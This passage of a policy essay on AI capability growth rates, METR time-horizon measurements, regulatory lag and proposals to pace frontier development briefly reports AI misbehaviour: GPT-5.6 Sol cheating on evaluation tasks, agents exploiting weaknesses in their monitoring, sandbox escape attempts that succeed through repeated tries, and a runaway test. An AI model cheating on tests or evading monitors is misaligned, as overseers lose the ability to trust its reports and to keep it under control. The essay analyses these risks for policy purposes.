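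The doubling time can also determine the length of the warning window. Suppose a type of failure becomes possible once agents can complete tasks of a certain length, and the first signs of trouble appear when they can complete tasks one eighth as long. The window then lasts three doublings, which is 21 months if capability doubles every seven months but only 12 months if it doubles every four. An 18-month response would be in time at the slower rate and too late at the faster one. In general, if signs appear at 1/k of the dangerous level,

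window = d × log₂(k).

Nobody knows k for an escape or any other severe failure. If an ability appears suddenly or a model hides it, k could be close to 1, which would leave almost no window however slowly capability grows.

This calculation is useful for laws and institutions, which take months or years to change, but not for emergencies. Even if capability doubles every four months, it grows by only 37% in 55 days, so this growth hardly affected OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack.

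### What doubles

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual measure of growth, the 50% time horizon. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, had AI models try the same tasks, and calculated the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. For OpenAI's o3, that length was about 110 minutes.

The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it does not show how long an agent can work alone, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If the horizon grows 23-fold from one hour, the newer model can complete half of the tasks that would take a newly hired programmer about three working days. This does not make it 23 times as dangerous or as likely to escape. A physical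 barrier might work equally well against the older and newer models, but human review of the agent's work would probably become less effective because there is more to read and it is harder to follow.

The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

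Researchers know the growth rate of AI time horizons better than the horizons' current length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period and 131 days since 2023. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

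METR's time horizon estimates became much less precise as models improved. Understanding AI points out that the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in May 2026, and METR considers anything above that unreliable with the tasks it had. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. The same page reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its horizon could be 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if it is left out, or more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

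A law that applied to models with a horizon above 40 hours would therefore have been impossible to enforce against GPT-5.6 Sol, because nobody could tell whether its horizon was that long. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

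### Benchmarks and real work

Some critics think the trend greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which depends on other people and on knowledge of earlier decisions.

Naam makes the most detailed version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing benchmark forecasts with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, AI agents could handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and the gap would be larger without that adjustment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra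 at real work?*, likewise found that none of six leading models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

These results show that the level is lower in real work, but they are less clear about the rate of growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
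|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. At success rates of around a quarter to a third, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success between June and October. Both findings can be true if the difficulty of tasks that agents can sometimes complete is growing faster than the difficulty of tasks they can complete reliably.

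An agent can cause some failures with less reliability than it needs for useful work. A company won't let an agent launch training runs if it succeeds only 35% of the time, so low reliability slows adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But an agent that tries to break out of a sandbox can often try again. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The 50% horizon may therefore be a better guide to the risk of escape than the 80% horizon, unless a monitor catches the failed attempts.

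### Whether AI is accelerating its own development

If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time itself will shrink. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to staff, internal data and scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on its own index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

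Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, along with METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR's wider range for the true speed-up is 1.3 to 3. Outsiders cannot examine the reasoning closely because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster.

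Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger boost to researchers' work. Suppose half of a company's yearly progress used to come from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). New methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of the amount of work, so a threefold gain needs nine times as much work. Later ideas are also harder to find, and Cotra's rough estimate is ten times as much.

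Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report about a twelvefold boost. METR considers those reports very weak evidence because they came from informal polls. The rest of the argument depends on simple assumptions about how research works, and Cotra accepts that the true figure could be much higher or lower. If the acceleration is self-reinforcing, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

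Naam offers another explanation, that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the lab's internal index had risen steadily and that about 88% of code changes still needed human steering or contributions. But in an interview reported by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

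These two accounts are hard to reconcile but do not strictly contradict each other. AI might have provided a growing share of the gains while other sources of progress contributed less, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of later or unreleased models.

If Anthropic's speed-up applied to task length across the industry, a four-month doubling time would fall to about two months. During an 18-month rulemaking process, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would then grow to several hundred times what it was at the start. This is not a forecast, since it extends a one-year trend at one company well beyond anything METR can measure, but it shows why the dispute about acceleration matters to lawmakers.

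### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree about how long such growth could last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away or more. The researcher Ege Erdil was more sceptical in a debate that Patel published in November, giving a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

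Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of them against what happened in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, were further off than AI experts, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

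Specialists in AI risk made similar mistakes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest AI time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. METR estimated time horizons of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February and about 16 hours for Mythos Preview in May. The AI commentator Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

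This record is a reason to distrust slow forecasts, but it mostly covers benchmarks and revenue, which are easy to count. It is weaker evidence about how soon AI will do whole jobs or overpower institutions. Patel's and Erdil's forecasts also differ less in practice than they appear to. A law that took 18 months from December 2026 would start in mid-2028. Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers around the end of 2028, and Erdil gives a one-in-five chance of something more extreme by then. On either view, governments may have time for only one round of legislation before it is seriously tested.

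### How long institutions take

The table applies the growth formula to some enacted and proposed laws. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the dates for the EU's high-risk rules.

| Step | Delay | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models begin (August 2025) until the AI Office can enforce them (August 2026) | 12 months | 3 times | 8 times |
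| EU postpones its high-risk rules (July 2026) until the first of them apply (December 2027) | 16 months | 5 times | 16 times |
| Illinois governor signs SB 315 (July 2026) until yearly audits begin (2028) | At least 17 months | 5 times | 19 times |
| Congress passes the SAFE AI Act until most measures start | 18 months | 6 times | 23 times |

These delays are only the last part of the response lag, which also includes the time legislators spent noticing a problem and agreeing on a law. The delays are partly useful, though, because companies often prepare before a deadline and auditors need time to learn what to look for. An audit that started a month after the Illinois law would probably have been a formality.

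Some dangers have to be addressed before a model is released for anyone to download, because nobody can recall it afterward. The second *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) estimates that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the gap at about three months for the best Chinese model in December. Epoch AI estimated six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. If a closed model showed a dangerous hacking ability today, a downloadable model could have it by next summer, before any law with a delay like those in the table took effect.

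Outside evaluators respond faster than legislators but have little capacity. METR is a nonprofit with about 30 people, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and AI companies give it free computing credits. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, and that its most immediate concern is that the number of people who can independently evaluate AI systems is growing slowly. Measuring one model's time horizon takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases altogether.

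What these people can do depends on the access they get. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it and used five tasks. METR did not assess whether the model was aligned, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary. METR's later study of Anthropic's research went much deeper, but it took 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic finished training one new internal model in August or September and another in September or October. By the time METR published its findings, the models that were new when the study began were no longer Anthropic's latest.

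Governments have similar problems. The EU's AI Office waited months to test Mythos because of US export controls, so more staff would not have shortened the wait. The UK's AISI stopped its own runaway test within about an hour of an alert because it had the access and authority to do so. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That leaves company safety teams as the fastest responders, but they answer to managers who also want to release products.

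Some of the lag occurs even where the science is not difficult. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. OpenAI, for example, needed no new research to find out that its agents shared a server with a route to the internet.

### Whether AI also speeds up the overseers

AI could shorten the response lag as well as the doubling time. Claude has searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for misbehaviour, which no human team could have done, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode catches far more dangerous commands than human testers do. AI companies can also assign more people to safety work. OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026.

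But AI helps most with work that a computer can check, and much of oversight is not that kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations for AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR now rates Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. For now, though, AI seems to speed up the training of models more than the design of tests for them.

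Greatly speeding up one part of an institution's response can still leave the total lag long. Suppose a regulator takes 18 months to respond to a problem: three to notice it, six to decide, six to build capacity and three for the rule to take effect. AI monitors then cut the time to notice by 90%, and AI tools halve the time to build capacity, but the legislature debates at its old speed and companies still get three months to comply. The lag falls to 12.3 months (0.3 + 6 + 3 + 3). If AI has meanwhile cut the doubling time of capability from 7 months to 3.5, the rule takes effect when systems are about 11 times as capable as those it was designed for, compared with 6 times before. To keep that gap at 6 times, the regulator would have had to halve the whole lag, to nine months.

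Using AI to oversee AI can make checks faster, but this helps only if people can tell when the checks fail. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that developers increasingly use AI this way, including in safety tests, and that human operators may struggle to verify the oversight system itself.

### Proposals to slow capability growth

After the Hugging Face attack, some people inside AI companies called for preparations for pacing, which means deliberately slowing or capping capability growth so that safeguards can catch up. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. By early August it had 1,324 signatories, according to the software developer Willison (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and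 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The letter asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not demand an immediate one, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Zvi supports this request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, arguing that companies and governments will be unable to coordinate in a crisis unless they have prepared. In terms of the response lag, the proposal would mean building the capacity to slow down before the warning.

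Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the main obstacle to a slowdown. Every company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But each gains by continuing whether or not the others stop, so without a reliable way to check on rivals, they all race. In September Amodei went further than the letter and called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. As part of its commitment to pacing, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

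On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) names the yardstick that Pachocki suggested, which is perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text it has not seen:

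perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position i. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. A lower number means better prediction.

A limit on perplexity would capture gains that a limit on computing power would miss, because much of the recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. But Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By OpenAI's own figures, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, mainly because of later training and longer reasoning, and a perplexity limit would have missed almost all of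 that improvement.

Perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln pᵢ is 260 for both. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 100, their perplexities are e² (about 7.4) and e^2.6 (about 13.5). Regulators could avoid this problem by dividing the sum by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would still need to agree on a secret test text that no company had used in training.

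Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to cooperate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious. If reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue reward, as the experiments with o3 suggest, a limit on pretraining could slow one kind of progress while making models harder to trust.

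Agreements between competitors may also be illegal. In September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker to issue but would protect companies less in court.

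International proposals are even less specific. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The table compares the proposals.

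| Proposal | What people would measure | Who would verify it | If a rival refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Depends on tools that people have yet to build | Probably governments, with companies' help | Governments would have to negotiate or use pressure |
| Amodei's voluntary slowdown | The speed of model development | Outside evaluators, where companies let them in | The rival gains ground |
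| Altman and Brockman's limits | Perplexity, as a suggestion | So far, companies publish their own figures | The rival gains ground, unless governments enforce the limits |
| UN global framework | Still to be negotiated | Independent oversight, in a form not yet decided | Countries would have to agree on a response |
| Paris Call | Results of outside tests "where appropriate"; alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers | Nothing; the US, China, Google and Meta have not signed |

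None of these proposals yet has both an agreed measure and a way to deal with a company or country that refuses. Amodei's evaluators come closest to solving verification, since METR's work at Anthropic showed that outsiders with enough access can estimate how fast a company is progressing. But Anthropic hid most of the evidence from the public, and a rival deciding whether to slow down would want to see it.

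### The case against slowing down

Opponents of pacing argue that delay harms both AI companies and their users. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), says that companies recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors match it, so each week of delay cuts into that period. The companies have also invested heavily in data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to almost the whole world. AI is already useful in healthcare, research and education, and a slowdown would postpone further benefits to users.

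Critics quoted in Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* argue that people learn to defend themselves against AI by working with it, so a pause could make society less safe. Events in 2026 lend this some support, since OpenAI and Anthropic discovered weaknesses in their monitoring only after their agents had exploited them. However, a pause in training more capable models need not stop companies from studying the ones they already have.

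The objection about rivals is harder to answer. If the best Chinese model is three months behind and US companies alone stop for six months, the Chinese developer could catch up halfway through the pause and lead by three months at the end. The pause might still delay frontier progress somewhat if the rival depends on copying US models. Anthropic has complained of "industrial-scale distillation", in which developers train their models on the answers of better ones. But a country that expects to lose its lead is unlikely to agree to a long pause for the sake of that delay.

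A pause also helps only if regulators use the time to hire staff and make decisions. In the growth formula, doubling the doubling time has the same effect as halving the lag. Capability grows about fivefold during an 18-month lag if it doubles every 8 months, and by the same amount during a 9-month lag if it doubles every 4 months. A government cannot slow the world's AI development without rivals' cooperation, but it can hire inspectors, secure access to models and decide in advance who may stop a dangerous test. These steps would be useful whether Patel or Erdil is right.
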